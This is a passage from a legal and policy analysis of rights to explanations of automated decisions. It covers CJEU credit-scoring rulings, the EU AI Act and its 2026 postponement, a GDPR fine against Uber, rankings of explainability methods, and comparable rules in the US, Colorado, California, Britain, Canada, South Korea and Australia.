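In the first ruling, *SCHUFA Holding* (December 2023), a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving their score from SCHUFA, the German credit bureau. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

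Germany's Federal Court of Justice had accepted in 2014 that a credit bureau makes no decision when it calculates a score, but the CJEU rejected that argument. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to grant a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. If SCHUFA's reading had been accepted, nobody would have owed the applicant a proper explanation, because the bureau would have made no decision and the lender did not know the formula.

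The CJEU also settled an older question by holding that Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits solely automated decisions outside its exceptions. Such a decision is therefore unlawful even if the person never objects.

The court did not say how to decide whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score. A lender that refuses everyone below 85 percent clearly does, but one that also reads bank statements and sometimes approves people with low scores can argue that it does not.

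### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned an Austrian customer, whom the judgment calls CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to say more. It had sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this information did not let her understand how the agency had arrived at the score.

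That ruling became final, but the agency sent CK nothing further. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to act because it thought the agency had already done enough. CK then sued the city, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency still owed her. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
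- the mathematical formula
- the value that the agency had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the agency's account. There was good reason to check, because the information CK had received showed a very good credit standing, while the profile actually used had rated her unable to pay 10 euros a month.

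### What the agency had to explain

The CJEU held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of the result it produced for them. Scholars had disputed since 2016 whether this right existed. The court reasoned from the article's purpose that people cannot properly use their right to give their view of an automated decision and to contest it unless they understand the reasons for the decision. Recital 71, which is not binding, supported this reading.

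Some translations of the GDPR call for useful or relevant information and others for important or intelligible information, a difference Selbst and Powles had cited in 2017. The CJEU treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation has to be both relevant and easy to understand.

An organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step. The explanation must let the person understand which of their data the organisation used and how. The complexity of a system does not excuse the organisation from this duty.

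The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, so a post-hoc explanation that only imitates the model, as LIME does, is open to challenge. The agency's statement about equal weighting was open to the same challenge. The CJEU told the agency to explain how the actual profile had come about and why the result differed from the one it had sent CK.

The judgment also suggests that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it a sufficient explanation to tell her the extent to which a change in her data would have led to a different result. This closely resembles a counterfactual explanation, such as telling the refused applicant in the earlier loan example that an income of 36,250 euros would have been enough.

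But the CJEU only said that a national court could accept such an explanation. It did not say which changes the lender must report, or how many. A lender that mentions income and leaves out the missed payment could claim to have followed the suggestion, so lenders still have the freedom that Barocas and colleagues had criticised. Another part of the judgment reduces this problem, because people have a separate right under Article 15 to see their personal data and check that it is correct. The applicant could therefore find a wrongly recorded missed payment even if the counterfactual did not mention it.

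### Who gets to see a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if disclosure would reveal a business secret. The CJEU ruled that a country may not decide this in advance for every case. An organisation that considers part of the explanation secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

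The agency therefore can no longer judge its own claim to secrecy. CK may still not receive the formula, and the CJEU did not adopt her expert's list or give her a general right to enough material to test the agency's account herself. In a dispute over secrecy, a regulator or judge can test it, so the faithfulness of the explanation depends on whether they have the time and expertise. The CJEU's answer came more than five years after the Austrian ruling in CK's favour.

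### New duties for lenders and users of AI

Two newer laws extend the duty to explain beyond solely automated decisions. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive covers most consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros. The AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including those used for purposes listed in its Annex III, such as hiring, evaluating workers, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it.

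| Provision | Who owes the duty | To whom | What they owe | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation that makes the automated decision | The decision subject, on request | The procedure and principles actually applied | May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | A consumer whose credit assessment involved automated processing, on request | A clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks; a chance to respond; a review | 20 November 2026 |
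| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider | The deployer | A system transparent enough to interpret and use properly, with instructions | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | A person whom the decision significantly affects and who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but with obstacles |

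The Consumer Credit Directive's right to an explanation applies whenever the credit assessment involved automated processing. A lender cannot avoid it by having an employee sign each refusal, as it might hope to do under the GDPR. The consumer can also ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision, so the explanation comes with a remedy. But a directive works through national laws, so in a country that has not passed one, a consumer normally cannot invoke the directive against a private lender.

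Article 86 is also broader because it covers any decision that a deployer takes on the basis of output from a system on the Annex III list, except those for critical infrastructure such as water and road traffic. It requires an account of the whole decision, including the part that people played in it.

Under its third paragraph, Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. If software alone refuses a loan, the applicant already has a right to an explanation under the GDPR and, for most consumer loans, under national rules based on the directive, so Article 86 adds little. If a recruiter rejects a job applicant after reading an AI system's ranking, the decision may not be solely automated, and Article 86 could provide the applicant's only specific right to an explanation.

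The CJEU has narrowed the role of Article 86 by recognising a right to an explanation in the GDPR. The phrase "to the extent" suggests that the two rights can still complement each other. If the GDPR entitles someone to the logic of the software but not to an account of the official's role, Article 86 should entitle them to that account. A person choosing between these rights needs to know how far a human took part, which usually only the organisation knows.

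### Can anyone use Article 86 yet?

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, along with most of the AI Act. Six days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Article 13 and most of the other duties of providers and deployers. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation did not change the wording or date of Article 86, which is in a later chapter on remedies. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law firm's summary, confirms that duties the amendments do not address keep their original dates.

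On paper, then, Article 86 has applied since August. A deployer that wanted to refuse a request would still have two arguments.

The weaker argument concerns classification. Article 86 covers "high-risk" systems listed in Annex III, but Article 6, the rule that makes those systems high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A deployer could therefore argue that no such system is legally high-risk until December 2027. But the legislators call systems high-risk before the postponed duties apply. For example, the preamble to the 2026 regulation explains that providers of high-risk systems need permission to process sensitive data now to prepare for those duties.

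The stronger argument comes from Article 111, which the 2026 regulation also amended. Under that article, the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the new date only if the design changes significantly on or after that date. Every system that helps to make a decision today is in service before December 2027, so on a literal reading nobody can enforce Article 86 against a deployer until then.

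The better reading of the exemption is that Article 86 cannot yet be enforced, because the exemption frees operators from "this Regulation" without singling out the product rules. A court might read it more narrowly. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council describe it as a grace period that lets companies keep selling an unchanged model without new obligations or certificates, which fits a rule about products better than a personal right to an explanation.

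A private lender that keeps using a scoring system from 2026 would also remain exempt from the Act indefinitely after the delay ends in December 2027, unless the system's design changes significantly. It is unclear whether retraining the same model on newer data would count as such a change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same, so some benefit claimants might wait until then for the Act's protections.

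### The missing standards

The legislators said they delayed the requirements because the technical standards meant to show providers how to comply were not ready, and neither were alternative specifications, guidance and many of the national authorities. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows an official harmonised standard can presume that its system meets the corresponding requirements. Without one, the provider has to decide for itself when a system is "sufficiently transparent" for Article 13, and the regulator may disagree.

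The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again. Researchers also have no agreed test of whether an explanation is faithful, and postponement does not solve that problem for the people writing the standards. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", because legislators postponed the demands without fixing them.

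Article 86 would remain vague even if every standard arrived on time. Compliance with a harmonised standard creates a presumption about the system's design and documentation, not about the explanation that a deployer gives to a person. The 2026 regulation updates the list of guidelines that the European Commission has to write about high-risk systems, but the list covers Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, not Article 86. Courts will probably have to work out what "clear and meaningful" means case by case, as the CJEU did for the GDPR.

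### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The GDPR itself may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a second package of amendments, which would have rewritten Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions. One condition would have let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. The package would also have let organisations refuse Article 15 requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Organisations might then have been able to refuse someone who wanted an explanation mainly to prepare a discrimination lawsuit.

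EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the Council's first compromise text appeared to drop the proposed changes to the structure of Article 22. EDRi does not list the limit on access requests among the main deletions it welcomed.

On 21 October 2026 the Council agreed its negotiating position. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes provisions on the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, but mentions no change to Article 15 or Article 22. This is weak evidence that both articles would remain unchanged, because White's news report is short and the agreed text runs to 179 pages (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The European Parliament did not yet have a position, so negotiations over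 the final law could not begin. Until the two institutions agree, the existing articles and the CJEU's interpretation of them continue to apply.

### An 825-million-euro fine

The GDPR is also the only one of these laws that has led to a large penalty. In October 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, summarised a Dutch decision against Uber in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. According to the summary, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Suspended drivers earned nothing through Uber, and those whose ratings stayed low could lose their accounts permanently.

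The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which a human rights group submitted to the French regulator. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for breaking the ban on solely automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR and for not giving drivers enough of the information about those decisions that Article 13 requires. Uber has stopped the practices but has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

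The fine shows that a regulator can act against a pattern that no single driver could prove, which supports Edwards and Veale's case for relying on institutions as well as individual rights. It is less useful as a guide to adequate explanations, because the published summary does not discuss what a good explanation of a suspension would have contained. The authority punished Uber for leaving decisions to software and for giving drivers too little information. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, so the drivers waited at least four years, and the fine does not repay their lost income.

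The penalty for breaching Article 86 is less certain. The AI Act sets maximum fines for breaches of particular duties, but not for breaches of Article 86, so each country decides the penalty. The 2026 regulation gives the Commission's AI Office wider powers over the systems it supervises directly. The office can fine an operator for breaching any applicable provision, and can order the operator to give access to a system and explain it.

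### Which methods fit the law?

A company that wants to comply still has to choose a method of explanation. Research is of limited help because, as Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025) point out, most work on explainable AI is about technical measures, not legal compliance. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to address this in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* by ranking ten common methods by how well they meet the Act's requirements.

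A legal expert on the team first translated each article into properties that an explanation should have. For Article 86, these fall into three groups:

- Faithfulness: the explanation names the inputs that influenced the output and leaves out those that did not.
- Robustness: similar cases get similar explanations, and nobody can easily manipulate them.
- Simplicity: the explanation is short.

The researchers then scored every method from 1 to 5 on each property. Properties that the law fully requires have a weight of 1, and those it partly requires have a weight of 0.5. For each group of properties, the researchers took the weighted average and divided it by 5. The overall score is the plain average of the three group scores.

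Anchors, for example, scores 1 for stability, which Article 86 fully requires on this reading, and 3 for resistance to manipulation, which the article partly requires. Its robustness score is therefore (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 3) / (1.5 × 5) = 0.33. The table applies the same formula to four methods.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
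| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP ranks first, as it does for Article 13 and for the technical documentation that providers must prepare. The order stayed the same when Sovrano and colleagues varied the legal weights by up to 0.2. That check did not test the methods' scores, which matter more than the weights. ChatGPT produced the first version of those scores, and the researchers revised every one after reading the literature. They warn that the results do not prove legal compliance.

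SHAP's perfect mark for faithfulness is hard to accept. It applies to exact SHAP values, but companies often use approximations. Even exact values depend on the choice of reference customers. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for flexible models, exact values may also fail to show whether a higher income would help or hurt the applicant. The CJEU suggested giving CK similar information.

A high score also does not guarantee that a customer can understand the explanation. State and colleagues treat comprehensibility as a legal condition for a valid explanation and for using the rights that depend on it. A company that chose SHAP for its high score could still send a customer an explanation that a court found unintelligible.

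An earlier legal analysis, *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024), suggests that no single ranking could settle the matter. It examined data protection, product safety, liability and the duties of company managers, and concluded that each field of law needs explanations with different properties and that existing methods did not fully meet the needs of any field. The methods' main weaknesses were insufficient correctness and a lack of reliable estimates of how certain an explanation is.

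Article 86 also requires an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision, which none of the ten methods can produce. SHAP can divide a credit score among its inputs, but it cannot show whether the loan officer followed the score, checked it or overruled it. The deployer has to record that separately. A lender could therefore use a method with a perfect evaluation result and still fail to meet this requirement.

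### When the explainer lacks the evidence

The organisation that must explain a decision often bought the AI system from someone else. Article 86 would require an employer that uses a provider's hiring software to explain the decision, but the employer may see only a ranking of candidates. The provider has the model, the test results and the design records.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider to supply instructions that help the deployer interpret the output. The 2026 delay postponed this duty until December 2027, but the deployer's own duty to give an explanation, under Article 86, has formally applied since August 2026. If a court were to enforce Article 86 before December 2027, the deployer would owe an explanation without any right under Article 13 to the information it needed.

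Two supporting duties also start late. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system helps to make decisions about them, and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A rejected job applicant who was never told about the software may not know there is anything to ask about. Even if the applicant does ask, an employer that kept no logs may be unable to reconstruct why the software ranked the applicant where it did.

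The same split can arise with loans. The Consumer Credit Directive requires the lender to explain the assessment, even if an outside agency calculated the score by a secret formula. After *SCHUFA Holding*, the applicant can also ask the agency for an explanation if the lender relied heavily on its score. The agency can explain the score but may not know what else the lender considered. The two accounts can differ widely, as in CK's case, where the agency sent her a favourable picture of her credit but the phone operator acted on an unfavourable one.

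Authorities will be able to collect some of the missing evidence. Under the 2026 regulation, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can ask the national market surveillance authority for documents that the AI Act requires. The surveillance authority must get them from the provider or deployer if necessary. But providers of Annex III systems do not have to prepare the main technical documentation until December 2027, so there may be little to hand over before then. A deployer can protect itself sooner by making access to explanations, logs and test results a condition of buying the system. The Houston school district did not do this for its teacher ratings.

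## Duties to explain in the United States, Britain and elsewhere

Under most of the European rules, people have to ask for an explanation. American lenders have had to offer reasons for a refusal since the 1970s, whether or not they used software to make the decision. Newer laws in Colorado, California, Britain and elsewhere apply only to decisions that involve software, and they differ in what people learn about a decision and what they can do about it.

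### The notice after a refused loan

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned American lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress extended it to race, age and other traits, and required lenders to give reasons for refusals. Congress meant the reasons to expose discrimination and to show applicants where they had fallen short. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to state its reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them.

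The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. It isn't enough for a lender to say that the applicant's score was too low or that the application failed its internal standards. The official commentary on the regulation says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. Each reason must accurately describe a factor that the lender actually considered, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how the factor hurt the application. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

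A lender using a scoring model can pick the reasons by comparing the applicant with people who only just qualified or with all applicants. The commentary also accepts any other method that gives similar results. The first loan example shows how much this choice can matter. The applicant had a debt ratio of 0.6, two late payments and accounts four years old on average. Suppose that people who only just qualified averaged a debt ratio of 0.7, one late payment and an account age of 3.5 years, while all applicants averaged a ratio of 0.3, one late payment and an account age of seven years.

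| Factor | Applicant's points | Shortfall against people who just qualified | Shortfall against all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | −1.8 | None | 0.9 |
| Late payments | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Age of accounts | 0.4 | None | 0.3 |

A notice based on the first method cites only the late payments, while one based on the second lists the debt ratio first. Both are lawful and accurate, but they would lead the applicant to fix different things.

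Regulation B also includes sample forms, the best known of which is a checklist of common reasons, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", with a blank line for anything else. A lender that uses the form properly is protected, but ticking the closest box is not enough if the real reason is not on the list.

### Complex models and the consumer bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to machine learning in two circulars. In the first, issued in May 2022, the bureau said that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if it then cannot give specific and accurate reasons. Lenders could use post-hoc explanations only if they could check that the explanations were accurate, and the bureau warned that this might be impossible for some models.

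The second circular, in September 2023, dealt with the sample forms. If a lender uses an algorithm and refuses someone because of their profession, it probably cannot tick "income insufficient" as the reason. If it cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender should describe the spending that counted against the customer.

Neither circular was binding law. In May 2025, under new leadership, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents at once, so lenders can't assume it will enforce everything it published in the preceding years. But the duty to explain doesn't depend on the circulars, because Regulation B and its commentary already required accurate and specific reasons, with no exception for models that are hard to explain. Applicants can also sue a lender that breaks the rules, whatever the bureau's priorities.

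### What fifty years of notices show

The notices show that a legislature can require a whole industry to give reasons for individual decisions without banning statistical models. Lenders designed their scoring systems to meet this duty, and credit scores now routinely come with codes for the main reasons behind the score. This weakens the claim that explaining every refusal would cost too much, at least for models with a few dozen meaningful inputs.

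There is much less evidence that the notices help people. Mortgage lenders have to tell regulators why they refused applicants, but nobody has to record whether an applicant understood the reasons, found a mistake or later got a loan. A good test would compare refused applicants who received reasons with similar applicants who did not, but that is difficult because the law entitles every refused applicant to reasons.

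The benefit of checking the data is better documented. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders who relied on a credit report to name the agency that supplied it, and lets the applicant get a free copy and dispute errors. In a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study, about one in five participants had an error corrected on at least one report, and about 5 percent moved into a better risk category. Participants had help reading their reports, so the study shows how many useful corrections are possible, not how many people make them on their own.

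### Colorado replaces its law before using it

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI. It would have required companies to assess their systems regularly and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. If a decision went against someone, companies would have had to tell that person the reasons, how far AI had contributed, and what data it had used. The act was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to June after businesses objected, and repealed it before it took effect.

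The replacement is the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026. The law firm Davis Polk notes that it drops the duty of reasonable care, the mandatory risk programmes and the impact assessments. The act applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Davis Polk says that date depends on the attorney general finishing the accompanying rules, but the act contains no such condition.

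The new law covers software whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects its outcome. The decision must concern education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential public services, though many insurers and health-care organisations are largely exempt. An organisation must announce beforehand that it uses such software, for which a prominent public notice is enough. If the outcome is adverse, it has 30 days to send the person:

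- a plain description of the decision and of the software's role in it
- a simple way to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used
- an explanation of their rights to correct data and to have a human review the decision

The list does not include the reasons for the decision. If an employer told a rejected candidate that software ranked the applications and a manager chose from the top ten, it would have described the decision and the software's role without explaining why the candidate ranked low.

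### Putting the reasons back

The act leaves the details of the notice to the attorney general, whose office published draft rules in August 2026. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) restored much of what the legislators had left out. The notice would have to state the principal reasons specifically and, as under Regulation B, could not just refer to internal standards. It would also have to disclose:

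- any inference behind the decision, and the data that produced it
- the person's score, if a score was one of the reasons
- any fact that led to automatic refusal
- any missing information that the organisation would need to decide

An organisation that could not accurately explain the principal reasons would break the law. This is close to the consumer bureau's position in 2022, but it would apply to jobs and housing as well as loans.

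The sample notices in the August draft vary in usefulness. One tells a person refused help with the costs of buying a home that their income is above the limit of 75,000 dollars, which means automatic refusal, so the person knows exactly what to check. Another tells a bank customer that the bank sent their debt to collectors because of inferences about how likely they were to repay, based on location, credit score and payment history. The customer can't tell which of the three mattered most, or what was wrong with the location. The draft even accepts "health condition information" as a specific reason.

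The office issued a revised draft on 6 October. Kerry Thornhill, a master's student, objects in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that naming a type of data is different from giving a reason. A job applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If the notice said that the file showed four months of relevant experience and the job required twelve, the applicant could dispute the record, the requirement or how the employer had applied it. Thornhill also wants organisations to separate the factors behind a score from their own reasons for acting on it, a distinction Górski also draws for banks.

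Businesses want the rules to require less. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that several provisions go beyond the act. The October draft requires organisations to name every source of personal data, down to the individual data broker, school or court. The Chamber wants them to list only categories, because the act mentions "types, categories, and sources" and tracing every source may be impossible. It also opposes giving people their actual scores, because these could help someone reconstruct a model. A company could also object that the duty to state reasons goes beyond the act, which does not mention reasons. The attorney general's best answer is that the legislators asked for rules that give people "meaningful and understandable information" about decisions.

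The other main dispute is about when the law applies. Under the October draft, the software is presumed to have influenced a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed that output, and the decision matched it. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. That can happen, but an applicant cannot tell whether it did. The organisation can rebut the presumption with evidence such as records of an independent review, which only it can keep. Given how often people in experiments followed wrong advice from a model, it seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on the organisation.

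Consumer groups think the draft is still too weak. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, told the public hearing on 26 October that many of the rules would let organisations keep avoiding responsibility. The final version is due by the end of the year, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

### Review without a right to sue

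Colorado's remedies are more concrete than its duty to explain. A person can have incorrect data corrected and ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to change the decision, and must look at the primary evidence rather than default to the software's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the principal factors behind that output, so someone must be able to explain the system to the reviewer, even if the person affected never sees the explanation.

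In Colorado, the developer must give the organisation the information it needs for its notices, and this duty starts on the same day as the organisation's own. This avoids the problem in Europe, where an employer's duty to explain starts before its supplier's duty to give it any information.

But the organisation has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and people can demand correction of the facts behind a score or prediction, but not of the score or prediction itself. Organisations may also withhold trade secrets if they tell the person they have done so. Colorado's act gives the person no procedure similar to the one under the European rulings, in which a regulator or court decides whether a trade secret claim is justified.

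Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so nobody else can sue under it. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation before acting, unless it was deliberate or repeated. The legislature set aside 46,190 dollars for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. According to Crenshaw, the office has said it will concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". It may therefore not pursue a valid complaint from a person who receives a vague notice in January 2027.

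### California's choice between leaving and appealing

California's rules on automated decisions, which regulators adopted under the state's privacy law, also take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply only when software substantially replaces human judgment. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, writes that the rules don't cover a business if a person knows how to interpret the output, considers it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An employer whose recruiter does all this and still follows the software's ranking every time owes no explanation under these rules. In Colorado, the same ranking would probably count as a material influence.

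California's rules also cover fewer organisations than Colorado's. They apply to businesses that have annual revenue above roughly 28 million dollars, handle the data of at least 100,000 people or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing data. Colorado has no size limit and includes non-profit organisations. California's list of covered decisions includes lending, but its privacy law exempts personal data already covered by federal financial privacy law, so the rules will affect few ordinary bank loans.

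Before it collects the data, a covered business must give people a notice describing which kinds of information affect the output, how the business uses that output, what part a human plays, and how it would decide about someone who opts out. After the decision, people can ask how the system processed their information, what output it produced and how the business used that output. According to Zweifel-Keegan, this explanation includes the system's parameters, which could give an applicant more detail than a list of principal reasons, though the applicant may not be able to use them.

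The business must then offer either a way to opt out of the automated process or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Opting out is an unusual protection because it works even if nobody can explain the model, but applicants have to choose before knowing which process would treat them better. Some hiring and admissions tools are exempt from having to offer either option if they only assess people's ability to perform, work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. Someone rejected by such a tool could ask about the output but could not insist that a person reconsider it.

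### Britain permits more and promises safeguards

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the European Union, then loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lifted the general ban on solely automated decisions and allowed them subject to safeguards. The rules came into force in February 2026. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records or ethnicity.

The safeguards apply when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and no human was meaningfully involved. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them comment on it, get a human to intervene and contest the result. The act does not explicitly require this information to include reasons. People can still request meaningful information about the logic involved. British courts may follow the 2025 European ruling on explanations or read the same words more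 narrowly, because European judgments since Brexit do not bind them.

In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that existing law was "patchy and confused". The committee heard that people often do not know that AI is being used in ways that affect them, and cannot tell why a system produced its result. A right to contest a decision is of little use to people who do not know that AI made it. The report's examples include software that profiles prisoners and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

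The 2026 committee wants a dedicated AI law, a new regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses. It also criticises developers for passing liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are less able to spot risks. It puts more weight on who is responsible and who can enforce the rules than the 2018 House of Lords committee did, which focused on whether the system could explain itself. Both committees' proposals are only recommendations.

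### Canada, South Korea and Australia

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds most federal departments, not private companies. Before using a system, a department fills in a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four levels, according to how seriously and permanently its decisions could affect people. In the original version, a system at the lowest level needed only a general explanation of common results, which could be a web page. At the second level, people refused a benefit or service could ask for an explanation. At the two highest levels, the department had to include an explanation with the refusal, and a human had to make the final decision.

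This scale requires the most effort where mistakes do the most harm, but the department that wants the system also fills in the questionnaire. The directive also addresses the problem the Houston teachers faced, because a department that buys proprietary software must keep the right to examine and test it. The department must also test for unintended bias before it starts using the system. Because the directive is an internal government policy, people have to use existing appeals and court review to challenge a decision.

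South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also covers private companies. Operators of "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring and loan assessment, must have a plan for explaining the results, the main criteria behind them and the data used in training. This duty applies only as far as explanation is technically feasible, so operators owe less when their models are harder to explain. In 2022 the American consumer bureau, by contrast, treated a lender's inability to explain a model as a reason not to use it. The Korean government promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines. South Korea's data protection law separately lets people demand an explanation of fully automated decisions.

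Australia requires much less. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its privacy law must state in their privacy policies which kinds of personal information their software uses, and which kinds of significant decisions it makes or substantially helps to make. The rule does not require them to explain individual decisions to the people affected. In the earlier dispute over welfare overpayments, it would have made the agency disclose that it used income data, but not how it averaged that income, which is what people needed to know.

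### How the designs compare

| Law | Trigger | Content | Timing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | A refusal or other adverse credit decision | Specific principal reasons | 30 days from a completed application | Lawsuit; no duty to reconsider |
| Colorado | Software materially influences an adverse decision | The decision and the software's role; draft rules add reasons | 30 days after the decision | Data correction and human review, with limits |
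| California | Software substantially replaces human judgment | How the system works, its output and how the business used it | Notice beforehand; the rest on request | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions |
| Britain | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | No fixed deadline in the 2025 act | Human intervention and a right to contest |
| Canada | A federal department automates all or part of a decision | General or individual explanation, depending on impact | Published, on request or with the refusal | Existing appeals and court review |
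| South Korea | High-impact AI | Results, main criteria and training data, where feasible | No fixed deadline | Government orders and fines |
| Australia | Software makes or substantially assists a significant decision | Kinds of data and decisions | In the privacy policy | Complaint to the privacy regulator |

The oldest law is the simplest to apply because a lender must give reasons for refusing an American a loan even if it used no software. Nobody has to establish how much a human took part in the decision. Under the other laws, this can determine whether the person is owed anything. The organisation that made the decision holds nearly all the evidence, and it can also change whether the law applies by adding a human reviewer. Colorado's proposed presumption would reduce the organisation's advantage but not remove it.

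American credit law does less for applicants once they have the reasons for a decision. Someone who shows that a late payment was a clerical error can have the credit report corrected, but the lender does not have to reconsider the application. Colorado's act would require the lender to offer a review where commercially reasonable. Both laws will apply to most consumer loans in Colorado from January 2027. The federal notice will give the reasons, and the state act will add the sources of the data, a right to correct the data and the review. Colorado's job applicants and tenants will get comparable reasons only if the attorney general keeps that requirement in the final rules.
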